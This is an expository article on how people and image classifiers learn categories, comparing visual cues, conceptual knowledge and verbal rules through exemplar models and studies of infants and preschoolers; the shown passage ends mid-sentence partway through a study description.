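# Visual and conceptual information in category learning, and whether vision-only models can use verbal rules

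## What do visual information, conceptual information and verbal rules mean here?

Category learning is how a person or an animal comes to treat different things as the same kind of thing, such as seeing both a spaniel and a terrier as dogs. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for about a century, and engineers now train neural networks on photographs to do something that resembles it. In both fields, it is often hard to tell what information the learner is using. People can sort things by how they look, by what they know about them, or by a rule stated in words, and all three usually give the same answer.

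Visual and conceptual information conflict in some unusual cases. For example, a picture of a blackbird can look much more like a bat than like a flamingo. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, used twenty sets of pictures like this to see how adults handle the conflict. Twenty Stanford undergraduates read that the flamingo, "this bird", had only a right aortic arch in its heart and that the bat had only a left one, then decided what the blackbird's heart has. Across the twenty sets, the students gave the third item the property of its fellow category member 86% of the time, and they were fairly confident in their answers (5.8 on a 7-point scale). A separate group of eighteen students did see the resemblance, rating the look-alike pairs at 5.49 out of 7 for similarity and the same-category pairs at only 2.46.

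In an induction task like this one, a person learns that one item has a hidden property and chooses which other item shares it. The word "bird" appeared under the blackbird, so the students didn't have to identify the animal. They only had to decide whether being a bird mattered more than looking like a bat.

The blackbird goes with the bat by looks and with the flamingo by biological knowledge. A stated rule can produce either of these groupings or a different one. "Has feathers" puts the blackbird with the flamingo, "is small and dark" puts it with the bat, and "has wings" puts all three together.

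Visual information is what an observer can see of an object, such as its shape, colour, texture and parts. Conceptual information is knowledge about a category beyond how its members look, such as what they do, contain, are used for or descend from. A verbal rule is a condition for category membership that a person can state in words and check for each item.

### Rules without knowledge, and knowledge without rules

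A verbal rule need not contain any conceptual information. For example, anyone who can count can apply the rule "has more fingers than buttons" to a cartoon creature, but knowing that the creature fits the rule doesn't help them work out what it eats or who its parents were.

A rule of this kind comes from an experiment in *When Looks Are Everything*, in which 4- and 5-year-olds learned to tell invented animals called ziblets from others called flurps by the ratio of their fingers to their buttons. Two critics called this ratio a "profoundly arbitrary property". Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher (2007) replied in *What's beyond looks?* that the children had heard a reason for it: ziblets catch food with their fingers, which a chemical in their blood makes sticky, and they don't use their buttons. The children also heard that the two kinds live in different places and behave differently. That seems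 a fair reply. It also means that the experiment is not a pure case of an arbitrary rule, though the rule would be arbitrary without the story.

People can also know a lot about a category without having a rule that defines it. In *Categorization and Concepts*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho give Wittgenstein's example of games. Everybody knows a great deal about games, but no definition includes Frisbee, professional baseball and roulette while excluding wars and debates. Even "unmarried man" is a problematic definition of "bachelor", because it also fits the Pope. People don't apply a fixed definition of "mammal" either, since some change their answer when asked twice whether a bat is one.

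Conceptual information and verbal rules can overlap. In a well-known kind of story, scientists find that an animal that looks exactly like a raccoon has a skunk's organs, skunk parents and skunk young. People who hear the story often decide that the animal is a skunk. "Has skunk parents" is conceptual information and also works as a verbal rule, but nobody could check it in a photograph. A fair test of a network that receives only images would therefore use rules that describe things visible in the image.

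### Exemplars, prototypes and rules

Psychologists have three main accounts of what people store when they learn a category. The oldest is that they store a rule. In experiments from the 1950s, people picked out cards that varied in shape, colour, number and border, heard whether each one fitted the rule, and worked towards the rule by testing guesses. Goldstone and colleagues argue against this as a general theory, citing the missing definitions and wavering answers just mentioned. They add that people find some members of a category better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than an eagle, and a rule that both satisfy would not by itself explain the difference.

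According to the prototype account, people store the average or most typical member of a category and compare new things with it. If four lizards have tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches, the prototype's tail is 3 inches in versions that use the most common value and 4 inches in versions that use the mean. The comparison is based on overall similarity, which means likeness across many features with no single feature decisive, so the account naturally allows for borderline cases and for better and worse examples of a category.

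The exemplar account does without the average. An exemplar is a particular member of a category, stored in memory with its category. To have the category "bird", as Nosofsky (2012), in *The generalized context model*, puts it, is to have stored all the sparrows, robins, eagles and ostriches one has met. A new animal counts as a bird if it is similar enough to them, taken together. In the standard exemplar model, the similarity between a new item i and a stored exemplar j is

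s(i,j) = exp(−c × Σ_k w_k |x_ik − x_jk|)

Here x_ik is the value of item i on feature k (its size, say), so the bars give the difference between the two items on that feature. The model multiplies each difference by an attention weight w_k, adds up the results, and turns the total distance into a similarity. Identical items have a distance of zero and a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards zero as distance grows. The sensitivity c sets how steeply it falls. The probability that a person puts item i in category A is then

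P(A | i) = [sum of s(i,j) over the exemplars j in A] / [sum of s(i,j) over all stored exemplars j]

The attention weights are never negative and add up to one, so more attention to one feature leaves less for the others. Researchers usually estimate them from people's answers. Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024), in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, did this with cartoon animals that varied in eight features, so they estimated eight weights and one value of c for each participant. They also fitted a prototype model, which has the same formula except that a single comparison with the prototype replaces the sum over exemplars. The prototype model described most of their participants better. But they had deliberately chosen categories that tend to produce prototypes, and in many other laboratory studies the exemplar model has fitted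 better.

A numerical example shows how the weights affect categorization. Suppose someone has stored just one bird, a flamingo, and one bat, and describes animals by three yes-or-no features: dark, small and feathered. The flamingo is coded as 0, 0, 1, the bat as 1, 1, 0, and a new blackbird as 1, 1, 1. With c = 3 and equal weights of one third, the blackbird is at a distance of 2/3 from the flamingo and 1/3 from the bat. The similarities are about 0.14 and 0.37, so the probability of "bird" is about 27%. If all the weight is on feathers instead, the distance to the flamingo drops to 0 and the distance to the bat rises to 1. The similarities become 1 and about 0.05, and the probability of "bird" rises to about 95%. Increasing c brings this probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

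A person who has memorised some animals and looks only at feathers will give almost the same answers as someone using the verbal rule "if it has feathers, it's a bird". A rule about one feature looks like the case where that feature gets all the weight.

This doesn't work for every rule, though. One example is "more fingers than buttons", when the cartoon creatures are described by two features, number of fingers and number of buttons. A creature with 8 fingers and 7 buttons is at a distance of 1 from a creature with 7 fingers and 8 buttons, which breaks the rule, but at a distance of 5 from one with 3 fingers and 2 buttons, which obeys it. These distances stay the same whatever the weights, because the weights add up to one and the two differences are equal in each comparison. Attention alone can't produce this rule unless the difference between the two counts is itself one of the features,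 so the features a learner starts with matter a great deal.

Using a rule and judging by similarity can give the same answers, but Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, argue that they differ in how the mind matches a new item to what it has stored. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" leaves out nearly everything about the animal, and its condition is either met or not. Judging by similarity means comparing two detailed descriptions, which can match to different degrees. The stored knowledge may be the same in both cases. People use "monkeys like bananas" as a rule when they apply it to a particular monkey, and as a basis for similarity when they guess that gorillas like bananas too.

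### How an image classifier works

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image classifier turns these numbers into a category in two steps.

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features, through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the most common design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, describe the convolutional type, in which each layer slides small pattern detectors across the image and records where each pattern appears. Detectors in the early layers tend to respond to edges and blobs of colour, and those in later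 layers to larger things such as faces. Many newer encoders are transformers, which are built differently but also produce a list of numbers. The feature list has 4,096 entries in AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning.

The linear readout is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those features. It has one set of weights for each category, so every category gets a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

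p(category i | x) = exp(x · w_i) / Σ_m exp(x · w_m)

In this formula x is the list of features, w_i is the set of weights for category i, x · w_i is the weighted sum, and the sum at the bottom runs over all the categories. (These weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one, unlike the attention weights above.)

The network's weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in an image, measures how far the output is from a target, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect this error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with more images, often millions.

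The target can be a category label that people have supplied for each image. In self-supervision, the target comes from the images themselves. For example, the network may have to fill in a hidden patch or produce similar features for two crops of the same photograph. With paired text, the target is a caption. A second network turns captions into lists of numbers, and training moves each image's list closer to the list for its own caption and further from the lists for other captions. A vision-only model is a network that learned from images, with or without category labels, and never from sentences. A language-supervised model is one that learned to match images with text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

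A network trained on images with labels like "dalmatian" can still be called "vision-only", because it receives each label only as a position in a list, perhaps number 252 out of 1,000. If somebody swapped the names "dalmatian" and "teapot" in the list, training would run exactly as before and end with the same weights. The label therefore gives the network none of the word's meaning, such as that dalmatians are animals or that they bark.

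The labels do show which pictures people grouped together, and people may have used conceptual information to decide the groups. The choice of grouping also affects the features a network learns. Battleday and colleagues describe networks whose features agreed better with people's judgments of similarity after training on broad labels such as "dog" as well as on breeds.

An encoder's features can also serve as the x values in the exemplar model, which lets psychologists apply the model to ordinary photographs. Battleday and colleagues tried this on more than 500,000 human judgments of images from ten categories. Exemplar and prototype models did about equally well, and the choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, found that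 something like attention weights also helps. For photographs of animals, a network's raw features accounted for 58% of the variance in people's similarity ratings, and reweighting the features raised this to 84%, though the new weights came from human ratings. The network contained much of the right information but did not by itself give each feature the importance that people do.

Training does not ensure that a network uses the feature its makers intended. If every bat in the training set hangs in a dark cave and every bird stands in daylight, the network can label them all correctly by brightness alone. Brightness would then be a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in training but is not meant to define the category. Researchers usually detect shortcuts with a generalisation test, which uses items the network never saw in training. The test can reveal a shortcut only if some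 of those items break the link between the cue and the label, as a bat in daylight would.

### What counts as using a verbal rule

Asking whether a network can use a verbal rule combines three questions, and a yes to one doesn't answer the others.

In the sense that is easiest to test, a network uses a verbal rule if it sorts new items the way the rule specifies. Hahn and Chater distinguish rule-describable behaviour, such as planets moving as Newton's laws describe, from rule-following behaviour, such as a motorist stopping at a red light because they know the rule. Correct sorting shows that the network's behaviour is rule-describable, but not necessarily that the network follows the rule. Suppose the rule is that an animal belongs to a category if it has at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots. A person who checks that rule, a person who compares each animal with a prototype,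 and a network with a single layer of weights can all give the same answers.

A more demanding question is whether the network internally represents the rule's terms and their combination. For "more fingers than buttons", the network would have to track the number of fingers and the number of buttons separately, and a comparison between them would have to drive its output. Hahn and Chater argued that standard networks neither follow rules nor compute similarity, because they never match an input to anything stored; activity just flows through the weights. That may well be right on their definitions, but they were arguing from the general design of such networks. One has to look inside a particular trained network to find out whether it contains a finger count that affects its answers.

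People can also take in a rule stated in words and apply it. An adult who is told that ziblets have more fingers than buttons can sort the first creature they see, without any examples. They may make mistakes, since *Ignore Similarity If You Can* reports that people given a perfect rule are still swayed by an item's likeness to examples they remember. Someone who has a rule may also not use it for every purpose. *When Looks Are Everything* reports that the children who learned about ziblets used category membership to classify the creatures but ignored it when guessing at hidden properties. Still, adults and children can both take in a sentence. A classifier whose only input is pixels can't, so somebody has to add a route for language or translate the rule into something the network can take, such as a new set of readout weights.

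## What do infants and toddlers group things by?

Like an image classifier, a baby can't take in a verbal rule. It also can't explain its choices, so researchers have to infer categories from what infants look at, handle and copy and, more recently, from their brain activity. Different methods give different answers, which is a large part of why psychologists disagree about which categories infants form first.

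### Finding categories before speech

The most common method relies on babies getting bored. An infant sees a series of pictures from one category, perhaps a dozen horses, and then sees a new horse next to a zebra. If infants look longer at the zebra, they have presumably treated the new horse as more of the same. *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy* (Mandler, 2000) reviews studies in which 3-month-olds distinguished horses from zebras this way, and dogs from cats, which they told apart mainly by the face. These are visual categories, since a 3-month-old probably knows nothing about zebras except what the pictures show.

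Researchers can give older infants small, realistic models one at a time and measure how long they examine each one. After examining several animals, infants of 7 to 11 months examine a vehicle for much longer. But after several dogs, they don't examine a fish or a rabbit for any longer. Mandler and her colleague Laraine McDonough found that infants showed no sign of distinguishing dogs from cats at 7 months, began to at 9 months and clearly did at 11 months. So 3-month-olds distinguish dogs from cats in pictures, but 7-month-olds fail to do so with models.

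Brain imaging doesn't depend on what a baby chooses to do. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports usable functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans from 101 awake infants at about 2 months, 44 at about 9 months, and 17 adults. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Everyone saw three pictures from each of twelve categories, including cats, crabs, trees and shopping carts. The researchers compared the patterns of brain activity for every pair of pictures. If pictures of two different cats produce more similar patterns in a brain region than pictures of a cat and a towel do, that region carries information about the category.

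Researchers found brain patterns that distinguish categories at 2 months in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, where adults' brains also distinguish categories. They also tested a broader grouping into animate and inanimate things. After they controlled for size, elongation, colour and compactness, the correlation between this grouping and the brain patterns was 0.20 at 2 months, 0.55 at 9 months and 0.66 in adults.

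The scans showed categories in infants' ventral visual cortex, but not in a mid-level region on the outer side of the visual cortex that responds to objects in adults. That region had no category structure at either infant age, although its signal was about as clean as in other regions. The scans therefore didn't show babies' brains starting with simple features and building up to categories region by region, as one might expect.

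As far as anyone can tell, these categories are still based on appearance. Rubber ducks grouped with the animals at every age, including adulthood. The infants' patterns also matched the features of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the match was better after the network had trained on photographs than before. A version trained without labels gave similar results. O'Doherty and colleagues controlled for four simple features, but plenty of other visual information could separate a crab from a fence. They also chose pictures that produced strong and distinct responses in adults, so responses to everyday scenes might show less structure.

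Babies take longer to show these distinctions in their behaviour. O'Doherty and colleagues note that infants' looking doesn't reflect the division into animals, small objects and large objects until about 10 months. In a related study described in *Relating Infant Fixations to Adult Cortical Activation Patterns*, Spriet and colleagues recorded how long infants of 4, 10 and 19 months looked at isolated objects. The older the infants, the more closely their looking times followed activity in adults' visual cortex.

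### Dogs first or animals first?

On the traditional view, a baby first learns what dogs look like and then attaches other facts to that visual category, such as that dogs bark and eat. After seeing cats and birds eat too, the child eventually concludes that animals in general eat. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that the earliest generalisations rest on an inborn sense of similarity, an idea the psychologist Frank Keil nicknamed "original sim".

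Mandler argues instead that infants form broad concepts before narrow ones. In her account, infants run two processes from early on. One automatically registers what things look like and produces detailed categories such as dog and cat. The other requires attention and produces a rough idea of what things are, mostly from what they do. A baby notices that some things start moving by themselves and react to other things from a distance, and keeps that description but drops details such as legs, fins or wings. Dogs, fish and rabbits all fit the description equally well, so the first concept is something like "animal", and "dog" splits off later. This would explain why 7-month-olds treat dogs and cats alike when handling models of them, even though much younger babies can see the difference.

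The main evidence comes from an induction task without words. Mandler and McDonough (1996), in *Drinking and driving don't mix*, showed 32 infants aged 14 months a toy dog drinking from a cup or going to bed, and a toy car being started with a key or giving a doll a ride. The experimenter then replaced the dog or car with a different animal and a different vehicle, and handed the infant the cup, bed, key or doll. Before the demonstration, infants performed the action first on the right kind of object 30% of the time and on the wrong kind 10% of the time. Afterwards, they did so 67% and 11% of the time.

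Half the infants got test objects that resembled the originals, such as a cat or a truck, and half got objects that didn't, such as a fish or a motorcycle. Resemblance made no significant difference. The infants acted more often on the similar objects (55% against 42%), but Mandler and McDonough attribute most of this gap to the aeroplane, on which the doll wouldn't sit properly. With sixteen infants in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of resemblance.

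A second experiment, with sixteen infants, used things they had almost certainly never seen in action, such as an armadillo, an anteater and a forklift. Actions on the right kind of object rose from 32% to 72%, while actions on the wrong kind stayed at about 13%. In a third experiment, the adult also did silly things, such as holding the cup under a car's headlights. The sixteen infants still mostly chose the animal for drinking and the vehicle for the key. Their first actions on appropriate objects rose from 28% to 57%, while those on inappropriate objects rose from 16% to 22%. After a sensible first choice, they often copied the silly action too, so they had noticed it.

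Critics reply that animals may share enough visible features for infants to group them by looks alone. Animals tend to have faces and curved outlines, while vehicles tend to have wheels and straight edges. Pereira and Smith (2009), in *Developmental changes in visual object recognition between 18 and 24 months*, describe experiments by David Rakison and colleagues in which 14- and 22-month-olds grouped cows that had wheels instead of legs with vehicles, and vehicles that had cow legs with animals. Looks alone can also lead infants to learn broad categories before narrow ones. Quinn and Johnson found that 2-month-olds distinguish pictures of mammals from pictures of furniture but don't distinguish cats from other mammals. A simple neural network also learned the broad categories first when most of its inputs described facial features, which furniture lacks.

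Mandler answers that each of these cues explains some results and not others. Curved and straight outlines don't easily explain how infants tell furniture from vehicles, and she asks why a baby would assume that curved things drink. From 9 months, infants in the handling task separated birds from aeroplanes even though all the models had outstretched wings and similar shapes. Some of the model animals had no visible eyes or mouth, and some of the planes had painted faces.

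Before any demonstration, the infants already gave drinks mostly to animals, so by 14 months they had connected drinking with a class about as broad as "animal". This is a problem for the traditional account if it predicts that infants slowly extend what they know about dogs to other animals. But the class could still be based on appearance. Mandler suggested that animals might be too varied to group by appearance alone. The 2026 scans make this less likely, because the visual cortex of 2-month-olds already groups cats, crabs and birds together to some extent. The evidence that infants generalise broadly is therefore stronger than the evidence for Mandler's claim that a separate conceptual process produces these generalisations.

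### "This is a dax"

Toddlers can learn names, which gives researchers another way to study how they group objects. In a task that Landau, Smith and Jones introduced in 1988, an experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, says something like "This is a dax", and asks which other objects have the same name. Two- and three-year-olds usually choose the ones with the same shape, even if the colour or material is different, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias.

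Children aged 12 to 18 months do this much less consistently. According to Pereira and Smith, the shape bias grows between 18 and 30 months and appears when a child can say roughly 50 to 150 object names. It also seems to help children learn words, because toddlers whom researchers taught to attend to shape later learned new words faster in everyday life.

There are two main explanations for why children extend names to objects of the same shape. The first is learned attention. Many early nouns, such as "ball" and "spoon", name things that are alike in shape, so a child who learns enough of them gets into the habit of attending to shape whenever somebody names a solid object. The second is that children take a name to refer to a kind of thing and use shape as a clue to the kind. On this view, the choice looks visual but depends on what kind of thing the child thinks the object is.

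Bakopoulou, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Vocabulary and automatic attention*, tried to distinguish between these accounts by filming toddlers' eyes. They gave 66 children aged 17 to 31 months up to sixteen choices each between an object with the same shape as a "zup" and an object of the same material. Before hearing the name, the children looked equally at both objects, so they had no general preference for the matching shape. After hearing it, children who could say more nouns looked quickly at the object they would choose, while those who could say fewer were slower and looked back and forth more.

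The learned-attention account predicts the quick looks, and the slower comparison among less experienced children fits a more deliberate choice. But children could also become faster at making inferences about kinds with practice. Both accounts can also explain the link with vocabulary, since a child who knows more nouns has had more practice attending to shape and more evidence that shape indicates kind.

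Both explanations also assume that a toddler can see that two things have the same shape. This is easy with laboratory objects made to match, but a kitchen chair and an armchair have different outlines. Pereira and Smith tested how much detail children need to recognise an object. They asked 64 children, mostly between 18 and 24 months old, to pick a named object, such as a horse or a hammer, from a set of three. Some sets contained ordinary toys. Others contained the same toys covered in clay and painted black, which removed colour and texture but kept the detailed shape. The rest contained Styrofoam caricatures, with an average of four simple parts in the right arrangement.

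More and less advanced children differed only on the caricatures, and success with these correlated strongly with the number of object names a child could say. In an earlier study by Smith, children with fewer than 100 object names performed at chance with caricatures, while children with more than 100 recognised them as well as they recognised detailed toys. Pereira and Smith's second experiment showed that the less advanced children relied on individual features and parts, much like the children who grouped a cow that had wheels with the vehicles.

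The visual information children use changes during the same months in which they learn their first few hundred words, so they don't simply rely on looks first and knowledge later. It is unclear whether seeing overall shape helps children learn names, learning names helps them see overall shape, or both. *Developmental changes in the precision of visual concept knowledge* (Long, Ma and colleagues, 2024) asked children aged 3 to 11 to match words to pictures with similar-looking alternatives, and found that visual knowledge keeps improving long after those early months.

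### What helps a two-year-old learn a new word?

If conceptual knowledge came only after visual knowledge, toddlers learning a new thing's name should rely first on how it looks, and knowing its category should help only later. Yuile, Kueser and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of support at once in *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning*. They taught 135 two-year-olds the names of eight unfamiliar things, including a tapir, a lychee and a go-kart. There were two animals, two drinks, two fruits and two vehicles.

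For each child, the researchers called the two categories in which the child already said the largest share of common words "denser" and the other two "sparser". They also counted each item's perceptible features, such as having four legs or being red. The hedgehog had six and the tapir nine. The children heard each name ten times, then saw two of the new items side by side and heard one of the names. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The score was the logarithm of the ratio of time spent looking at the named picture to time spent looking at the other, so zero means no preference.

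Children scored 0.49 for words from their denser categories and 0.11 for words from their sparser ones, and the lower score was not reliably above zero. The estimated benefit of a denser category was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59). The number of perceptual features had no reliable effect overall (0.16, interval −0.20 to 0.49). More perceptual features did help children who could say few words, but the benefit shrank as vocabulary grew.

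That shrinking benefit would be expected if children relied on visual information first, but the evidence for it is not very strong. When the researchers analysed looking from 1 to 2.5 seconds after the name instead of 0.5 to 2 seconds, the benefit of a denser category remained, but the link between perceptual features and vocabulary disappeared. They preferred the earlier window because the statistical model fitted it slightly better. The benefit of a denser category also didn't depend reliably on vocabulary size, although it should grow with vocabulary if children shift towards conceptual knowledge.

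The result for denser categories is not purely conceptual either. A child who can name many fruits has also seen many fruits, and a lychee may look familiar for that reason. The researchers controlled for how many perceptual features a new thing had, but not for how many it shared with things the child already knew. (Some of these features, such as tasting sweet, aren't visual at all.)

Knowing what things are for is easier to separate from knowing how they look. In *Object Functions and Words Reexamined*, Weaver and Saffran (2025) showed forty toddlers aged 23 to 25 months pairs of videos in which someone used an apple, a ball, a crayon or a toothbrush. One video showed a normal use, such as brushing teeth with the toothbrush, and the other an odd one, such as trying to eat it. Longer looking at the odd version would suggest that the child expected the normal one. The toddlers had such expectations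 for some objects but not others. Their expectations were stronger for objects closely tied to one everyday use, and in children with larger vocabularies.

This fits a weak version of the visual-first order, because two-year-olds recognise many objects whose uses they don't yet seem to expect. It doesn't fit a general switch at some age from relying on looks to relying on knowledge, because a 24-month-old may know what one object is for but not another. The difference seems to depend partly on what the child has seen people do with each object.

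## When looks and category conflict, which do children follow?

By age four, children can answer questions about things they can't see, such as how an animal breathes. Researchers can therefore give them the kind of induction task that adults solved with the flamingo, the bat and the blackbird.

Gelman and Markman showed nineteen 4-year-olds twenty sets of three pictures. One set had a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked like the dolphin. The experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish", explained that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water, and asked how the shark breathes. The children chose the answer that went with the shared name 68% of the time. Another twenty children heard the shark called a "dolphin", so that name and looks agreed, and they chose the answer that fit both 88% of the time. A further twenty saw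 only the third picture in each set and were right 53% of the time, so the children hadn't known the answers beforehand.

The gap between 88% and 68% shows that looks had some influence on the children's choices. But seven of the nineteen children followed the name on at least fifteen of the twenty sets, and none followed looks that consistently. In a repeat with eighteen new children, the experimenter explained that there were two good answers and told the children to pick the best one. These children followed the name 73% of the time.

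These results count against the old idea that preschoolers can't see past appearances, but they don't show why the children chose as they did. A child might reason that the shark is a fish and that fish breathe alike, or might just notice that the experimenter used the same word twice.

### Is a name a sign of a category or one more feature?

In 2004, Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher proposed that young children treat a name as one more feature of an object, like its colour. On this view, a shared name makes two things more similar overall, and children generalise from one to the other because of that similarity. Kloos, Fisher and Sloutsky (2005), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Induction Early in Development*, cite evidence that young children, but not adults, think two things look more alike when they have the same name. They also argue that young children pay more attention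 to names than to visible features, and that this difference shrinks with age.

The exemplar model's formula shows how similarity alone could produce the choices Gelman and Markman saw, even in a child who has no idea that fish are a kind of thing with shared insides. Suppose a child gives 0.6 of their attention to the name and 0.4 to looks. The shark differs from the tropical fish only in looks, a distance of 0.4, and from the dolphin only in name, a distance of 0.6. With c = 3, the similarities are about 0.30 and 0.17, so the child infers that the shark shares the tropical fish's property about 65% of the time. If the child gives only 0.3 of their attention to the name, this falls to about 23%. These weights are invented, but the theory's own model also reproduced the children's choices.

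Gelman and Markman tried to rule out simple word-matching by using different words for the same kind of thing, such as "bunny" and "rabbit". Sixteen children who heard these pairs followed the category 63% of the time, compared with 68% for sixteen who heard identical names. But only one child in the "bunny" and "rabbit" group did so consistently, compared with five in the other group. Another sixteen children heard identical names but chose a coloured dot for the third picture, a choice to which the category is irrelevant. They followed the category 57% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. With groups this small, the six-point gap between 63% and 57% is weak evidence of a real difference. Children may also link some of the words because people say them together, a possibility relevant to *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children's inductive generalization*.

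Their experiment on weight and similar properties is harder to explain by word-matching. Twenty children saw the same kinds of pictures and heard the same kinds of names, but the hidden properties depended on visible ones. For example, the small tropical fish weighed 20 pounds and the dolphin weighed 100, and the children had to say how much the shark weighed. They followed the name only 49% of the time. If a shared name added a fixed amount of similarity, it shouldn't have mattered which property the children were asked about. A similarity theory could assume that attention shifts with the question, but it would then have to explain how a 4-year-old knows that looks are a better guide to weight than to breathing. The average includes many confused children, though. Four children consistently followed looks, four consistently followed the name, and twelve did neither.

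Godwin and Fisher (2015), in *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, left out the names. They showed 57 children aged 3 to 5 detailed pictures of things that children of this age can usually name. One set had a bird, another bird that looked different, and a bat that matched the first bird in shape and colour. The experimenter said that the first bird had, for example, "fisp cells" inside, and asked which of the others had them too. The 3-year-olds didn't reliably choose the category match over the look-alike. But no age group preferred the look-alike, although a theory based on visual similarity would predict that they would.

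Godwin and Fisher then added words, calling the two birds "bird" for some children and calling the first bird and the bat "brown" for others. Shared descriptions affected choices at every age, even though a word like "brown" doesn't name a kind. This fits the idea that words work as features, but "brown" could also have drawn children's eyes to the colour. Shared category names had no effect on the 3-year-olds. This is a problem for both theories, because a name should have helped these children whether they took it as a sign of the category or as an extra feature.

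### Ziblets and flurps

Sloutsky and his colleagues invented two kinds of creature, ziblets and flurps, for a test in which children knew the category but couldn't match names or single features. In the version that Kloos and colleagues describe, sixteen children aged 4 and 5 heard about a boy called Fritz, who lives on another planet and wants a pet. A magical shop sells ziblets, which are pets, and flurps, which are dangerous wild animals. The experimenter told the children that ziblets always have more fingers than buttons, and corrected their mistakes on eight practice creatures.

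The creatures came in two styles, which differed in features such as the size, colour and shape of their wings and tails. Each style was equally common among ziblets and flurps, so a child couldn't sort them by overall appearance. The category depended on whether a creature had more fingers than buttons, so counting the fingers alone wasn't enough either.

After practice, the children sorted new creatures correctly 95% of the time. They then learned that one creature had, say, thick blood, and chose which of two others also had it. One belonged to the same category but looked different, and the other looked similar but belonged to the other category. The experimenter used no names. The children chose the category match only 27% of the time, reliably below the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards, they still sorted the same test creatures correctly 82% of the time.

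So these children remembered the rule and knew which creatures were ziblets, but they didn't use that knowledge to infer what was inside them. This is much stronger evidence that children rely on similarity than anything in the shark experiment, because here a child could give the category-based answer only by using the category.

It is less clear how far the result extends to real animals. Susan Gelman and Sandra Waxman, who called the rule arbitrary, also objected that ziblets and flurps might seem to children like two varieties of bug, which would share most of their insides anyway. Sloutsky and colleagues replied that children who thought this would have chosen at random instead of preferring the look-alike. They also gave a real example of a similar rule, which wildlife researchers use to distinguish two species of mouse by the ratio of tail stripes to tail circumference. The example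 shows that real species can differ in this way, but it doesn't show that 4-year-olds would expect them to.

When Gelman and Natalie Davidson repeated the ziblet experiment in 2013, children chose the category match 27.5% of the time and adults 75%. Most adults therefore found the rule good enough to base an inference on. Some adults may only have guessed that the experimenter wanted them to use the rule they had just learned, which a 4-year-old is less likely to do.

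### Does a richer category help?

Gelman and Davidson argued that children use a category for induction when they have a reason to think it matters. In their main experiment, ziblets became animals that live in trees and eat grapes, and flurps became machines that come from factories and run on electricity. With these categories, 4- and 5-year-olds chose the category match 78% of the time. They did so 68% of the time when the hidden properties had unfamiliar names and 66% when both kinds were animals, although the last result was not quite reliable.

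But Gelman and Davidson had also changed the rule. Ziblets and flurps now had different patterns on their antennae, which the experimenter described as eyes and bolts, so children no longer had to compare fingers with buttons. A child could pick the creature whose pattern matched the first one's without thinking about animals or machines. The experimenter also showed the two kinds side by side and pointed out the difference.

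In *Conceptual influences on induction*, Sloutsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) tested the story and these aids to attention separately, in six experiments with 208 children and adults. In one, they kept the patterned antennae and the side-by-side comparison but removed the story, so the patterns were just round or sharp "teeth". In another, they kept the full story about animals and machines but went back to comparing fingers with buttons. The table below gives the percentage of choices that followed the category in their experiments and in two of Gelman and Davidson's.

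| How the kinds differ | Story about animals and machines | Ages 4–5 | Age 7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fingers or more buttons | No | 28% | 29% | 75% |
| More fingers or more buttons | Yes | 27% | 58% | 93% |
| Pattern on the antennae, pointed out | No | 66% | not tested | 85% |
| Pattern on the antennae, pointed out | Yes | 78% | not tested | 100% |

For the 4- and 5-year-olds, the visible pattern made a large difference and the story made little. Sloutsky and colleagues estimated the average effect of the attentional changes at 1.86 standard deviations and that of the story at 0.20. The 0.20 averages two quite different results: the story had no effect when children had to compare fingers with buttons, but with the patterned antennae it was associated with a rise from 66% to 78%. That rise compares 24 children in one laboratory with 16 in another, so it could easily be chance,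 but it could also be a modest real effect that these groups were too small to establish.

Sloutsky and colleagues also tested whether the task was too demanding for young children, since choosing the category match requires comparing fingers with buttons on three creatures while thinking about their insides. They trained fifteen more 4- and 5-year-olds on the induction task itself, telling them that animals with more fingers than buttons also have the same stuff inside and correcting their mistakes. On new trials without feedback, these children chose correctly 92% of the time. So 4- and 5-year-olds can use a rule like this for induction once they are told that it predicts what is inside. The other children seem not to have assumed that belonging to the same category is enough to predict this.

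This makes Gelman and Davidson's 78% weak evidence for early use of categories. When a category has an obvious visible sign, children who only match patterns will choose the same creature as children who use the category, so the children in the study may have been doing either.

### At what age do children start to follow the category?

Badger and Shapiro, in *Evidence of a transition from perceptual to category induction* (2012), tested a much wider range of ages, teaching 264 children aged 3 to 9 about two invented insects. Sandbugs have round heads for making soft burrows, and Rockbugs have pointed heads for digging in rock. Before each question, the children watched a pale, legless young bug grow into an adult. They learned, for example, that this adult had cold blood, and chose whether the young bug or an adult of the other kind did too. The adult of the other kind looked more like the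 first adult, but the young bug had the same head as the first adult and was the same animal at an earlier age.

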